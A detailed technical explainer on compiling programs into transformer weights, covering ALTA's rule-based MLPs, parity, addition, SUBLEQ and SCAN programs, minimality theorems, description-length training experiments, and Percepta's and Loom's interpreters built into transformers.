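| `parity` = 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| `parity` = 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| `parity_left` = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `parity_left` = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| `done` = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| `done` = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| `done_left` = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `done_left` = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All the rules read the vector as it was before the MLP, so rule 3 can change `done` while rule 2 tests it. But two rules must never change the same variable at once. If two rules both moved `parity` from 1 to 0, they would leave −1 in one dimension and 2 in the other. A rule's conditions must also include the old value of the variable it changes, because that value determines which dimension the compiler subtracts from.

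ALTA's ability to overwrite a variable distinguishes it from Tracr as much as its shared weights do. Tracr never reuses a dimension, so the parity loop written out in RASP would need a new version of `parity` for every iteration, and each additional bit would make the model wider as well as deeper. ALTA uses the same two dimensions for every iteration.

### Clearing what attention has written

Four of the seven rules, rules 4 to 7, only clear the two attention output variables after each use. They are needed because an attention head adds its result to the residual stream and can't erase what is already there. In the first layer of the example, position 2 receives `parity_left` = 0, stored as (1, 0). In the second layer it receives 1, stored as (0, 1). Without clearing, the sum would be (1, 1), which doesn't represent either value. The compiler generates such rules for all attention outputs,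 and no other rule may write to these variables.

A clean-up rule has a single condition, so its bias is 0 and its hidden unit equals the value of the dimension it reads. The rule subtracts that value, even if it is a fraction such as 1/2. This is useful when a head has selected no position, because the softmax still spreads attention over some positions and the head writes a meaningless average.

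### Why the MLP has four layers

The two matrices in the example are the last two layers of a four-layer MLP. The first two layers convert numerical and set variables into one-hot codes so the rules can test them the same way as categorical ones. If a program has only categorical variables, as the parity program does, the compiler can leave these layers out. The activation function is a clipped ReLU, which sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. It equals the difference of two ordinary ReLUs, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

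A second parity program in the same paper uses the conversion to determine parity from a count of the 1s. It counts them in a single layer with Tracr's method for counting selected positions, so for an input with three 1s the head outputs 1/4. The first two MLP layers round this number to the nearest bucket and produce that bucket's one-hot code. A rule for that bucket then sets `parity` to 1, because three is odd.

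The program needs a bucket for every possible count, so inputs with up to 20 ones require 21 buckets. The buckets also get closer together as the count rises. The head's outputs for 3 and 4 ones differ by 0.05, but those for 19 and 20 differ by only 0.0024. The sequential program needs many more layers, but its seven rules are enough for any number of ones.

### Relative positions

The sequential program still depends on the input length in how it encodes positions. `idx` and `idx_left` each take one dimension per position, so inputs of up to 40 bits need 80 dimensions for positions and only eight for everything else. A program built for that length has no encoding for position 41.

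A third version of the program removes both variables by using relative positions. Some transformers add to each attention score a number that depends only on the distance between the two positions. An ALTA programmer can list the distances at which a head may attend, such as −1 for the position immediately to the left, and the compiler sets the added numbers so that the head attends only at those distances. The heads for `parity_left` and `done_left` then need no position codes, and the same weights work for inputs of any length.

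The first position has no left neighbour, so this version places a start marker before the input. The marker begins with `parity` = 0 and `done` = 1, and the first bit combines with it as any other bit does with its left neighbour. The seven rules stay the same, but [1, 0, 1] now takes three layers instead of two. Shaw and colleagues point out that an earlier transformer construction for parity takes only two layers but needs more numerical precision as inputs get longer. Their program needs only four binary variables, though this doesn't show whether training would find such a program.

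Relative positions also make it easy to write a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) gives a short ALTA program that executes one step of such a machine per layer. Each position of the transformer represents one cell of the tape and stores the machine's current state, that cell's symbol, and a marker that is 1 if the machine is at that cell.

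In each layer, one attention head copies the symbol in the marked cell to every position. All positions then look up the same transition and update their copies of the state, but only the marked cell changes its symbol. Two more heads attend to the positions immediately to the left and right, so that a cell can take over the marker when the machine moves into it. Longer computations need more layers and longer tapes need more positions, but the rules stay the same.

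### 10,000 rules instead of 11,881,376 table entries

Rules save the most hidden units when few combinations of values matter. Shaw and colleagues give the example of an MLP that checks whether a five-letter string is one of 10,000 words. A full lookup table needs 26⁵ = 11,881,376 hidden units for this, while one rule per word needs 10,000.

An ALTA program that recognizes five-letter words can start with the variable `is_word` set to 0 and use one rule per word to change it to 1. The rule for "apple" has six conditions, one for each letter and one for the old value of `is_word`, so the compiler turns it into a row with six 1s and a bias of −5. Strings that aren't words need no rule because `is_word` is already 0. The five letters and `is_word` take 132 dimensions, so the first matrix has 1.3 million entries with rules and about 1.6 billion with the full table.

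The paper calls the full table a naive approach, and a careful Tracr programmer could do better. Lindner and colleagues explain that a Tracr lookup table has an entry for every pair of values of its two inputs, and that functions of more inputs are built up from such pairs. A programmer could therefore read the word letter by letter and keep only the beginnings that occur in the vocabulary. There are at most 10,000 four-letter beginnings, plus one value for "none of these", so the table for the fifth letter needs about 260,000 entries. That is far fewer than 12 million but still 26 times the number of rules, and the program has to store the intermediate results.

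An MLP that computed the parity of 20 bits at once would need 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rules, one for each combination with an odd number of 1s, because changing any bit changes the answer and so no condition can be dropped. The sequential program needs only seven rules because it handles one bit per layer. An ALTA programmer can often choose between using many rules and using many layers. The largest program in the 2024 paper translates simple commands into sequences of actions. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but its compiled MLP has fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

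### ALTA and Tracr compared

| | Tracr | ALTA |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different in each layer | The same in every layer |
| Number of layers | Fixed by the program | Can depend on the input |
| Variables | Categorical, numerical | Categorical, numerical, sets |
| Changing a variable | Creates a new one | Overwrites the old one |
| Attention selects by | Any condition on two variables | Equality or set membership |
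| If a head selects nothing | Attention goes to the start marker | Result is undefined |
| MLP on categorical variables | A lookup table over all values or pairs | One hidden unit per rule |
| Positions | Absolute | Absolute or relative |
| Output | Categorical or numerical | Categorical |
| Layer normalization | None | None |

Tracr is more convenient for some programs. `frac_prevs` outputs a fraction, which Tracr allows, but an ALTA program would have to convert it into one of a fixed list of categories. Tracr can also compile programs into models in which positions cannot attend to later ones, as in most language models. Shaw and colleagues say ALTA programs could run in such models with small changes to the interpreter and the transformer code, but they leave this for later work.

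### Arithmetic, probabilities and other limits

ALTA is weak at arithmetic because its rules can only test whether variables have particular values. To add two eight-bit numbers in one step (dropping any final carry), a program needs a rule for nearly every pair, or about 65,000 rules. The adder in the 2023 SUBLEQ machine does this with 64 hidden units by using the MLP to add numbers and compare the sum with a threshold. An ALTA program can use far fewer rules by adding one digit per layer, but the calculation then takes longer.

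An ALTA model returns one category at each position, so the language also can't express a probability distribution over outputs, which is what a language model produces for the next token. Lindner and colleagues note that parts of real language models often make certain tokens somewhat more or less likely, which neither RASP nor Tracr can represent.

In their 2025 paper, Shaw and colleagues changed the compiler in ways that ease both limits. They needed transformers that could represent any computable probability distribution, for a theoretical argument about how to measure a network's complexity. They made four changes:

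- A binary variable can take one dimension instead of two. If a rule requires it to be 0, the rule's row contains −1 in that dimension.
- A numerical variable no longer needs buckets, though rules can't test a variable that has none.
- A rule can add a fixed amount to a numerical variable. Two rules, one for +1 and one for −1, are enough to count to any number.
- A program can have several numerical outputs, which the model uses as the scores from which a softmax computes probabilities.

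The modified compiler can count without limit and produce probabilities, but its programs can still base decisions only on categorical variables, so they must bucket a count before using it in a decision.

An attention head still gives equal weight to every position it selects and none to the rest, so it can't compute an average in which one position counts for 70% and another for 30%. Trained heads can do this, and Lindner and colleagues point out that binary attention limits which algorithms RASP can express.

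ALTA leaves out layer normalization to simplify compilation. It might be possible to put it back for programs with only categorical variables. Each of these variables contributes exactly one 1 to a position's vector, so all positions have the same number of 1s when they reach the MLP, provided that every head has found a match. Normalization would then shift and scale every vector in the same way, and a compiler could correct for this in the weights. The contribution of numerical and set variables differs from position to position, so the correction would have to differ too.

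*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research on language models and compilers, describes ALTA as extending Tracr with loops and other dynamic control flow. According to the survey, the main limitations of compiling programs into network weights are that the programs are small and the range of operations is narrow.

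## What ALTA programs can express and what training finds (2024–2025)

An ALTA program proves that a transformer can run an algorithm, but not that training would find the weights. In 2024, Shaw and colleagues compiled programs for parity, addition, SUBLEQ and a language benchmark, and the compiled models passed every test. The transformers they trained on parity and the language benchmark fitted the training data but failed on longer or unfamiliar inputs.

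### Adding numbers of any length

The seven-rule parity program with relative positions works on inputs of any length. The addition program does too, using the column method taught in schools. For 34 + 56, the input is a start token, the symbols 3, 4, +, 5 and 6, and an end token. The answer, 90, appears at the positions of the 5 and the 6.

Three binary variables serve as pointers to the current digit of each number and to the place for the next digit of the answer. Two attention heads copy the current digits to every position. Four more heads let each position read its right-hand neighbour, so the pointers can move one place left per layer.

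| Layer | What the MLP does | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the pointers to the last digits | 0 |
| 2 | Adds 4 + 6 + 0 and writes 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Adds 3 + 5 + 1 and writes 9 | 0 |

The program then writes the final carry, if there is one, and halts. Shaw and colleagues give the total as N + 2 layers, where N is the number of digits in the larger number. Their printed listing appears to take N + 3, because it uses one layer to detect the start token and another to write the carry.

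The compiled MLP has 884 rules, which list the result for each combination of digits and carry, however long the numbers are. The model correctly added every sampled pair of numbers with 1 to 50 digits.

### SUBLEQ in three layers per instruction

The ALTA interpreter for SUBLEQ stores one memory cell at each position. Programs and data share this memory, so a program can rewrite itself, which the 2023 machine did not allow. Each instruction occupies three neighbouring cells and takes three layers to execute. In the first, three heads read the instruction's addresses. In the second, two more heads fetch the operands, and the MLP subtracts them and writes the result. In the third, the MLP selects the next instruction.

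The machine in the 2023 preprint needed nine layers per instruction, but its MLPs were far smaller. If a memory cell can hold N different values, the ALTA interpreter needs on the order of N³ rules, while the 2023 machine needs about log N hidden units. The number of rules is cubic because a rule that writes a result must specify both operands and the address. For eight-bit values, N³ is about 16.8 million. Shaw and colleagues checked the interpreter on simple SUBLEQ programs.

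### Parsing commands layer by layer

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, tests whether a model can recombine familiar words by having it translate commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Its hardest versions either reserve long examples for testing or, in the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, combine the same words as differently as possible in training and testing. As of 2024, no transformer had reliably solved these versions without help from a symbolic method.

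The ALTA program first works out the structure of the command with a shift-reduce parser, which keeps a stack of symbols. If the symbols at the top of the stack match a grammar rule, the parser replaces them with one label and records the rule ("reduce"). Otherwise it moves the next word onto the stack ("shift"). With NT as the label for a phrase, it parses "jump twice" as follows.

| Action | Stack | Rule recorded | Words left |
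|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | | jump twice |
| Shift | jump | | twice |
| Reduce | NT | NT → jump | twice |
| Shift | NT twice | | none |
| Reduce | NT | NT → NT twice | none |

The recorded rules form a tree, which the program traverses to write the actions. Extra "memory" tokens in the input provide positions for the stack, the tree and the output. Attention heads fetch the top three stack symbols and the next word, and the MLP carries out one parser action per layer.

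The compiled model translates every SCAN example correctly. It has 13 attention heads, and transition rules keep its MLP below 2,000 hidden units even though more than 10⁶⁰ combinations of values are possible. The longest commands can take up to 512 layers, though Shaw and colleagues think a more efficient program probably exists.

### Which rules the training data require

To predict whether training could recover such a program, Shaw and colleagues check how much of it is used on the training data. They run the program on every training input and collect the sets of variable values that reach the MLP. A rule set is minimal for the training data if removing any rule, or any single condition from a rule, would change the MLP's output for at least one of the collected sets.

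Suppose each training input for parity contains at most one 1. The sequential program has a rule that changes `parity` from 1 to 0 when the current bit is 1. The rule never applies in training, so the rule set is not minimal. Without it, the program still gets every training input right but gives the wrong answer for [1, 1].

Two theorems connect minimality to the training loss

```
loss = α · (sum of absolute values of all MLP parameters)
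     + sum over training data of |MLP output − program's output|
```

where the absolute difference is summed over all dimensions and α is positive. The first term favours small weights, and the compiled weights make the second term zero.

- **Theorem 1.** If the rule set is not minimal, the compiled weights are not a strict coordinate-wise local optimum.
- **Theorem 2.** If the rule set is minimal and α is less than 1, they are one.

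A point is a strict coordinate-wise local optimum if any small change to one parameter, with all others held fixed, increases the loss. The theorems cover only the MLP and only programs with categorical variables, and they exclude the rules that clear attention outputs.

Theorem 1 holds because some parameters have no effect on the model's output on the training data. In the example with at most one 1, the hidden unit for the unused rule is always 0, so its output weights never matter. Shrinking one of these weights reduces the first term and leaves the second at zero.

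For Theorem 2, suppose an output weight of a rule changes by a small amount ε. Minimality guarantees that the rule applies somewhere in the data, so the error there grows by at least |ε|. The first term can fall by at most α|ε|, which is less. Changing the bias similarly increases the error, because lowering it weakens the hidden unit when the rule applies, and raising it switches the unit on slightly when one condition fails. Minimality guarantees that the data contain both cases.

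Both theorems also hold for a penalty on squared weights if α is below 1/(2K), where K is the largest absolute value among the compiled parameters. In the sequential parity program, K is 3 because of a bias of −3, so α must be below 1/6.

Theorem 2 does not guarantee that training reaches the compiled weights from a random start. It also leaves open whether changing several parameters together could lower the loss.

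### Training on execution traces

Ordinary training gives a model only the correct final answers. Shaw and colleagues instead train on the program's intermediate steps, which they call trace supervision. They run the program in ALTA's interpreter and record every variable at every position before and after each MLP step. They then convert these records into vectors and train an MLP to map each "before" vector to its "after" vector. They add a little noise to the inputs so that the MLP tolerates small numerical errors. The compiler supplies the rest of the transformer.

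Training a model on the correct intermediate steps requires a known program, so it is mainly useful for diagnosing failures. If the model still fails on new inputs, the cause must be something else, such as the training data or how the program encodes positions.

### Three ways to compute parity

Shaw and colleagues compared their three parity programs: the sequential one with absolute positions, the sequential one with relative positions, and the one that counts the 1s in a single layer. The training inputs had up to 20 bits, and the generalisation tests used inputs of 21 to 40 bits. The full programs were correct on all of these inputs.

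For each program, they also made a minimal version by deleting the rules that no training input uses and resetting the codes for positions that do not occur in training. They did not check for unnecessary conditions within the remaining rules. The minimal versions behaved differently:

- The sequential program with absolute positions failed on inputs longer than 20 bits, because it had no codes for the later positions.
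- The counting program handled longer inputs with up to 20 ones but failed beyond that, because it had no rules for higher counts.
- The sequential program with relative positions worked at every length. Short inputs already use all seven of its rules, and the rules do not depend on position.

Models trained on traces succeeded and failed in the same places as these minimal versions. The table also includes eight models that were trained only on answers and had 8 or 40 layers, with or without shared weights.

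| Training | Up to 20 bits | Over 20 bits | Over 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces: sequential, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traces: sequential, absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Traces: counting | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Answers only, relative positions | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| Answers only, absolute positions | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |

The models trained only on answers resembled the counting program most closely. Those with relative positions did better than chance (about 50%) on longer inputs only because some of these inputs contained no more ones than the training inputs. Once the number of ones was even slightly above 20, the models gave the same answer to every input with that number, so their accuracy switched between 0% and 100% as the number of ones increased.

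A model with 40 shared layers and relative positions has enough depth to run the sequential program on all the test inputs. However, it scored 54% on the longer inputs, while the corresponding model with eight layers scored 65%.

The minimal counting program has 31 rules and the sequential one has seven, so training did not favour the program with fewer rules. Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers tend to learn the simplest RASP program that fits the data, but the number of ALTA rules is evidently not the relevant measure of simplicity here. The number of layers fits better, since the counting program needs only one. This evidence comes from the models' answers, and Shaw and colleagues did not establish that the trained models count ones internally.

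### Extra layers did not help on SCAN

The minimal version of the SCAN program, built from the training examples alone, still scores 100% on the length test and all three MCD tests. Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers on the same data, with only the correct outputs as supervision. These models had separate encoders and decoders, while the compiled model is a single encoder. The encoder and decoder each had up to 256 layers with shared weights and up to 64 without.

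Every model fitted the training set, but test accuracy ranged from 1% to 13%, and more layers did not improve it. On the length test, the accuracy of models with shared weights and relative positions fell from 11% with two layers to 5% with 256. Since two layers were enough to fit the training examples, some shallow method must work on those examples but not generalize to the test. Shaw and colleagues suspect that training tends to find methods that use few layers, as it seemed to in the parity experiment.

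### What other ways of training can find

These failures come from particular training setups, and a different setup can do better even without intermediate steps. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, trained looped transformers on tasks including parity, copying and addition. They gave the model each input, its correct output, and the number of loops to use, which for parity equals the number of bits.

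During training, the model repeats the same block of layers a set number of times for each input, such as five loops for a five-bit input and four for a four-bit input. The loss compares only the final output with the correct answer. Because the same block has to work for both lengths, training encourages it to learn a reusable step. The model receives the original input again in every loop and has no positional encodings. During testing, it either runs the known number of loops or stops when it is most confident.

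Fan and colleagues found that models trained this way generalised well to longer inputs. By contrast, the 40-layer parity model with shared weights in the ALTA experiments ran its layer 40 times on every input, with no information about how many steps that input needed. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so they do not isolate the effect of providing the number of steps. They do show that a model trained on parity without traces can generalise well to longer inputs.

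A model can reach the right answer without following the expected steps. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained looped transformers to find the node eight steps along a path in a graph, supervising only the final answer. In one model, which ran its two layers eight times, the intermediate predictions advanced mainly one node per loop on some inputs and mainly two on others. In a model with six loops, they advanced at irregular speeds. Both models stayed on the final node once they reached it, even when run for extra loops.

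A loop with shared weights can therefore perform different algorithmic steps on different passes, because each pass starts from a different hidden state. Wu and colleagues tested this by changing the state while keeping the looped layers frozen. They trained a linear map to make the next loop advance one node beyond the answer, which raised accuracy on that task from 48.2% to 99.6%. Another map made the same layers advance two nodes, with 98.2% accuracy. ALTA programs similarly record their current stage in a variable, so the state determines what the shared weights do next. *Mind The Gap*, a 2025 paper that cites ALTA, uses neural compilation to quantify gaps between mechanisms in algorithmic reasoning.

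### Counting the bits in a model

In September 2025, Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to study a training objective that explicitly rewards simplicity. It comes from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best model is the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the inputs X, and the sender wants to transmit the labels Y. The sender first transmits a model h, then whatever the receiver still needs to recover the labels:

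```
total bits = −log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h)
```

Here α(h) is the prior probability of the model, and is unrelated to the α in the theorems on minimal rule sets. The second term measures how well the model predicts the labels. For 100 labels, it is 100 bits if the model gives each correct label a probability of 1/2, and 0 bits if the model gives each a probability of 1.

The model's description length depends on the choice of prior. A prior that uses 16 bits per weight gives every million-weight network a description length of 16 million bits, even if the function it computes is very simple. Shaw and colleagues wanted the description length to reflect the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. This measure is universal because switching to another general-purpose programming language changes it by at most a constant.

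A finite transformer can't run every program, so the definition uses a family of transformers with increasing limits on time and memory. The objective is asymptotically optimal if, for any dataset, its minimum is at most a constant above the lowest total achievable by programs within the same limits. As the limits grow, that lowest total approaches the lowest achievable by any program.

### Why the proof uses compiled weights

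To prove that such an objective exists, Shaw and colleagues need to show that every program z has transformer weights that compute the same function and take no more bits to describe than the length of z plus a constant. Showing only that some weights compute the function is not enough, because those weights might take too many bits to describe.

The modified ALTA compiler constructs the weights. The attention heads and MLP emulate a universal Turing machine with a separate tape for its program. Special tokens before the input represent this tape, and each token's embedding stores one program bit as +1 or −1. The attention and MLP weights are the same for every program, so they add only a constant to the description length.

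A computation of up to R_t steps takes R_t + 2 layers, where the last two compute the output scores. Because the layers share their weights, allowing more steps adds no weights, but a larger memory adds embeddings for the extra prompt tokens. Other constructions could also work. Shaw and colleagues examine one alternative, storing the program in the MLP, but the number of MLP parameters then grows with the square of the program's length.

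The first proof gives the compiled weights for a program of length |z| a prior probability of 2^(−|z|), so their code length is exactly |z| bits, and gives all other weights a probability of zero. This prior is enough to prove the result, but it is useless for ordinary training because almost any change to the weights makes their code length infinite.

### An objective that gradient descent can use

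The second proof uses an objective that an optimizer can minimize. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, called the posterior. The number of bits needed to encode the model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the posterior and the prior, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. A weight that must have a precise value takes more bits than one that can vary freely.

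The prior for a group of weights is a mixture of Gaussians, and training adjusts it along with the model. The prior can put narrow peaks at the most common values, so a network with only a few distinct weight values has a short description.

A prior with several peaks makes it more efficient to send a program bit as the sign of a weight. If the prior is a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, getting the sign right 99.9% of the time takes about 1.7 bits. With narrow peaks at −1 and +1, it takes one bit and the sign is practically never wrong. The unused part of the program tape adds no bits because its posterior can equal the prior. The compiled weights therefore again take |z| bits plus a constant to encode, and Shaw and colleagues prove that this objective is also asymptotically optimal.

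The guarantee applies to the minimum of the objective, which an optimizer may not find. The constant can also outweigh the other terms for small models and datasets.

### Optimizers miss the compiled solution

Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity, again training on up to 20 bits and testing on 21 to 40. They compared random starting weights with weights compiled from the sequential program with relative positions. This program is a known simple solution against which to measure the optimizer, although it does not emulate a Turing machine.

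The test required further changes to the compiler. The transformer had 42 layers, and randomly initialised models this deep would not train without normalization, which ALTA's models lack. The researchers therefore added the tanh function, which keeps values between −1 and 1. They also changed the codes for categorical variables from 0s and 1s to −1s and 1s, and scaled up the compiled weights so that the outputs stayed close to −1 or 1.

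| Starting weights | Objective | Model cost (bits) | Label cost (bits) | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three models fitted the training data perfectly, but the compiled solution's objective value was over 3,000 times lower than that of the solution found from random weights. The optimizer therefore stopped far above the minimum, even though the compiled solution may not be the minimum itself. At least on this task, the failure was one of optimization.

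The random-start result above came from Adam, a widely used optimizer. Training with plain stochastic gradient descent gave a slightly lower total, about 2.6 million bits, but the resulting model predicted the training labels much worse and was 49.6% accurate on longer inputs.

To look for the cause, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer MLP to copy four bits. A hand-built solution came to about 99 bits in total, while the best training run from random weights came to 337. The hand-built solution's prior had several narrow peaks, but during training the prior collapsed into a single broad peak. They suggest that better optimization methods would need to prevent this collapse.

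## Interpreters stored in transformer weights (early 2026)

Training from random weights did not find the compiled solution to parity, even though that solution has only seven rules. An interpreter for a realistic set of instructions is much larger, so the people who put one into a transformer in early 2026 calculated the weights instead of training them. Percepta, an AI company, announced an interpreter on 11 March that generates one token at a time, as a language model does. Loom, which Turkcan published in April, loops over a fixed-size table, like the SUBLEQ machine of 2023. Percepta's interpreter and Loom both run C programs.

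### A machine that writes down every step

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer from Percepta whose weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which compilers can translate C and C++. The transformer takes a program as tokens and generates its execution trace. It has seven layers, a width of 36 and 18 attention heads per layer. Going by the printed code, the layers have 63,504 weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back.

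Unlike the SUBLEQ machine, Percepta's transformer can't overwrite memory, because each token can attend only to earlier ones and the trace only grows. Tzamos compares the trace to a notebook whose earlier lines can't be edited. To get a variable's current value, the transformer has to find the line that last set it.

WebAssembly instructions work on a stack. "Push" puts a number on top, and "add" replaces the top two numbers with their sum. For 3 + 5, the trace looks like this:

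| Instruction | Value in the trace | Change in stack depth | Depth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 3 | 03 00 00 00 | +1 | 1 |
| Push 5 | 05 00 00 00 | +1 | 2 |
| Add | 08 00 00 00 | −1 | 1 |

The transformer then outputs 8 and halts. Each value is a 32-bit integer stored as four bytes, lowest byte first, the same order in which carries move through an addition. A closing token records the change in stack depth. No instruction takes more than five tokens.

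### Adding up changes to find the pointers

Before it can add, the transformer must compute how deep the stack is and which instruction comes next, and it does both by summing changes. If all the keys in an attention head are equal, the head gives every token the same weight and returns the average change. Multiplying this by the number of tokens gives the total. For example, if the program and the trace so far come to 40 tokens, three of which carry changes of +1, +1 and −1 while the rest carry 0, the average is 1/40, and multiplying by 40 gives the current depth, 1.

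The instruction pointer works the same way. An ordinary instruction adds 1 to it, and a jump from instruction 9 back to instruction 4 adds −5. Another sum tracks how many function calls are still open.

The last step multiplies the average by the number of tokens. Because both vary, an ordinary ReLU MLP can only approximate the product. In Percepta's gated MLP, each hidden unit computes ReLU(g) × v, where g and v are different linear functions of the position's vector, so a unit can compute the product exactly.

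### Looking up an address on a parabola

To read stack slot or memory cell i, an attention head has to find the token that wrote to it. Percepta's heads have only two dimensions each, too few for Tracr's one-hot codes or the SUBLEQ machine's binary ones. One dimension would not be enough, because the score would be the query times the key. The highest score would then always go to the largest or smallest key, and the head could never select one in between.

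Two dimensions are enough if the keys lie on a parabola. A token that writes to address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a token that reads address i gets the query (i, 1). Their dot product is

```
(i, 1) · (2j, −j²) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²
```

Since i² is the same for every key, the highest score goes to the key for which (i − j)² is smallest, and that is 0 when j equals i. With six addresses and i = 3, the scores are:

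| Address j | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 9 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 8 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 5 |

A wrong address scores at least 1 less than the right one, however many addresses there are. The minus sign is essential, although at least one online copy of Tzamos's post prints the key as (2j, j²). With that key, address 5 would score 55 and be selected by mistake.

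Percepta's construction uses "hard-max" attention, which returns the value whose key scores highest, or the average of the values if several keys tie. Tzamos describes each head as an array that all the tokens share. Each token writes one value at one index and may then read one value at another.

### Finding the latest write

Ties matter because a program usually writes to the same cell more than once. In the example, slot 1 of the stack first holds 3 and later 8. Both writes have the same key, so the formula as it stands would return their average, 5.5.

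*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) solves this problem in a theoretical construction by giving each token a time coordinate that increases along the trace, such as −1/(t + 1) for token t. One can add this number to the second coordinate of a parabolic key. It lies between −1 and 0, so it can't make up for a wrong address, but it does separate old writes from new ones. Counting only the three writes in the example, the scores for slot 1 are:

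| Write | Slot | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 3/4 |

The head correctly returns 8.

Long runs and large memories make this harder. A million tokens into a trace, the time coordinates of neighbouring tokens differ by only about 10⁻¹². 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent all the squared addresses exactly only up to address 4,096. The number of bits the theoretical construction needs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it cannot run forever at a fixed precision.

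*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) instead keeps the size of the numbers nearly constant. Its machine for w-bit words stores everything as +1 or −1, and its weights, apart from the biases, are at most 2 in absolute value. But it has 2w + 6 layers and a width of 9w + 62, so a 32-bit version has 70 layers and a width of 350.

### Searching the convex hull

When a transformer generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens. Each attention head normally compares every new query with every cached key, so each head makes a million comparisons for the millionth token and about 500 billion over a trace of a million tokens.

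Percepta avoids this by treating the keys as points in a plane. The score measures how far a point lies in the direction of the query, and the farthest point in any direction is a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band makes around all the points. The parabola is curved, so every address is a corner, and the hull puts the addresses in order without ruling any out. Along its upper edge, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, as 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 do in the table.

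This allows a binary search. The computer compares two neighbours near the middle, addresses 2 and 3. Address 3 scores higher, so the peak can't be at 2 or below. It then compares addresses 3 and 4, finds that 3 scores higher again, and stops. Searching a million addresses takes about 20 comparisons. Older writes to an address lie directly below the latest one, where the search can ignore them.

For a trace of a million tokens, the hull reduces comparisons from 500 billion to about 20 million per head, plus the work of adding new points. When Tzamos calls this "exponentially faster", he means the time for one lookup grows with log t instead of t. The sums don't need a search, since the computer can keep a running total. The record of the trace still grows with every token.

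The shortcut depends on the small heads. Tzamos notes that it extends to three-dimensional heads but quickly becomes less efficient beyond that, and the heads of large language models commonly have 64 or 128 dimensions. He suggests training large models with many two-dimensional heads instead, though how capable they would be is, in his view, an open question.

### Speed, demonstrations and released code

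Percepta's transformer generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. Each instruction takes up to five tokens, so the transformer executes at least 6,000 instructions per second. Tzamos reports that it solved a famously hard Sudoku by the Finnish mathematician Arto Inkala in under three minutes. At that speed, it could generate about five million tokens in three minutes. According to daily.dev, Percepta also demonstrated the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to match two sets of items.

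The system solved every puzzle in the Sudoku benchmarks Tzamos used. Many neural networks fail on these puzzles, but this system runs a conventional solver compiled to WebAssembly. If the solver is correct and the interpreter executes it exactly, the answers must be right. The result is good evidence that the interpreter stays exact over millions of tokens, but it doesn't show whether a network can work out how to solve a Sudoku.

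The March post does not make clear whether the weights were trained or constructed. Tzamos writes that the model "learns" an interpreter, but also mentions compilation machinery for generating its weights. Turkcan lists them in a comparison as "Constructed or trained, unspecified". The code, which Percepta released in March as transformer-vm, suggests that they were constructed, since its description is "Compile programs directly into transformer weights".

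*MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, a third-party version for Apple's MLX software, lists the original's components, which include a language for describing a computation as a graph, a program that evaluates the graph exactly, a builder for the WebAssembly machine, and a module for the weights. This is broadly Tracr's route from program to graph to matrices. Another component, a scheduler, uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best arrangement under constraints. Lindner and colleagues had suggested a solver of this kind for Tracr.

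Tzamos also proposes compiling a particular program into the weights, so that it no longer has to be supplied as tokens. The interpreter would then become a model for one task, like the models Tracr produces. A later version of the *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm* has a `wasm-specialize` command, apparently for this purpose. Percepta returned to the subject in a second post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*. PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights* describes the post as an account of turning traditional programs into weights.

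### Loom: 22 instructions and one subtraction

Loom keeps the table layout of the 2023 machine but has 22 instructions instead of one and eight layers instead of ten. Turkcan saves layers by making every instruction end in the same subtraction. The second layer fetches the operands, and its MLP prepares two numbers whose difference is the desired result. With b and c as the operands, these are some of the pairs:

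| Instruction | First number | Minus |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract c from b | b | c |
| Add c to b | b | −c |
| Add 1 to b | b | −1 |
| Copy c into b | c | 0 |
| Bitwise AND | b AND c | 0 |
| Shift b left | b shifted | 0 |

Most new instructions therefore require a few more hidden units but no extra layers.

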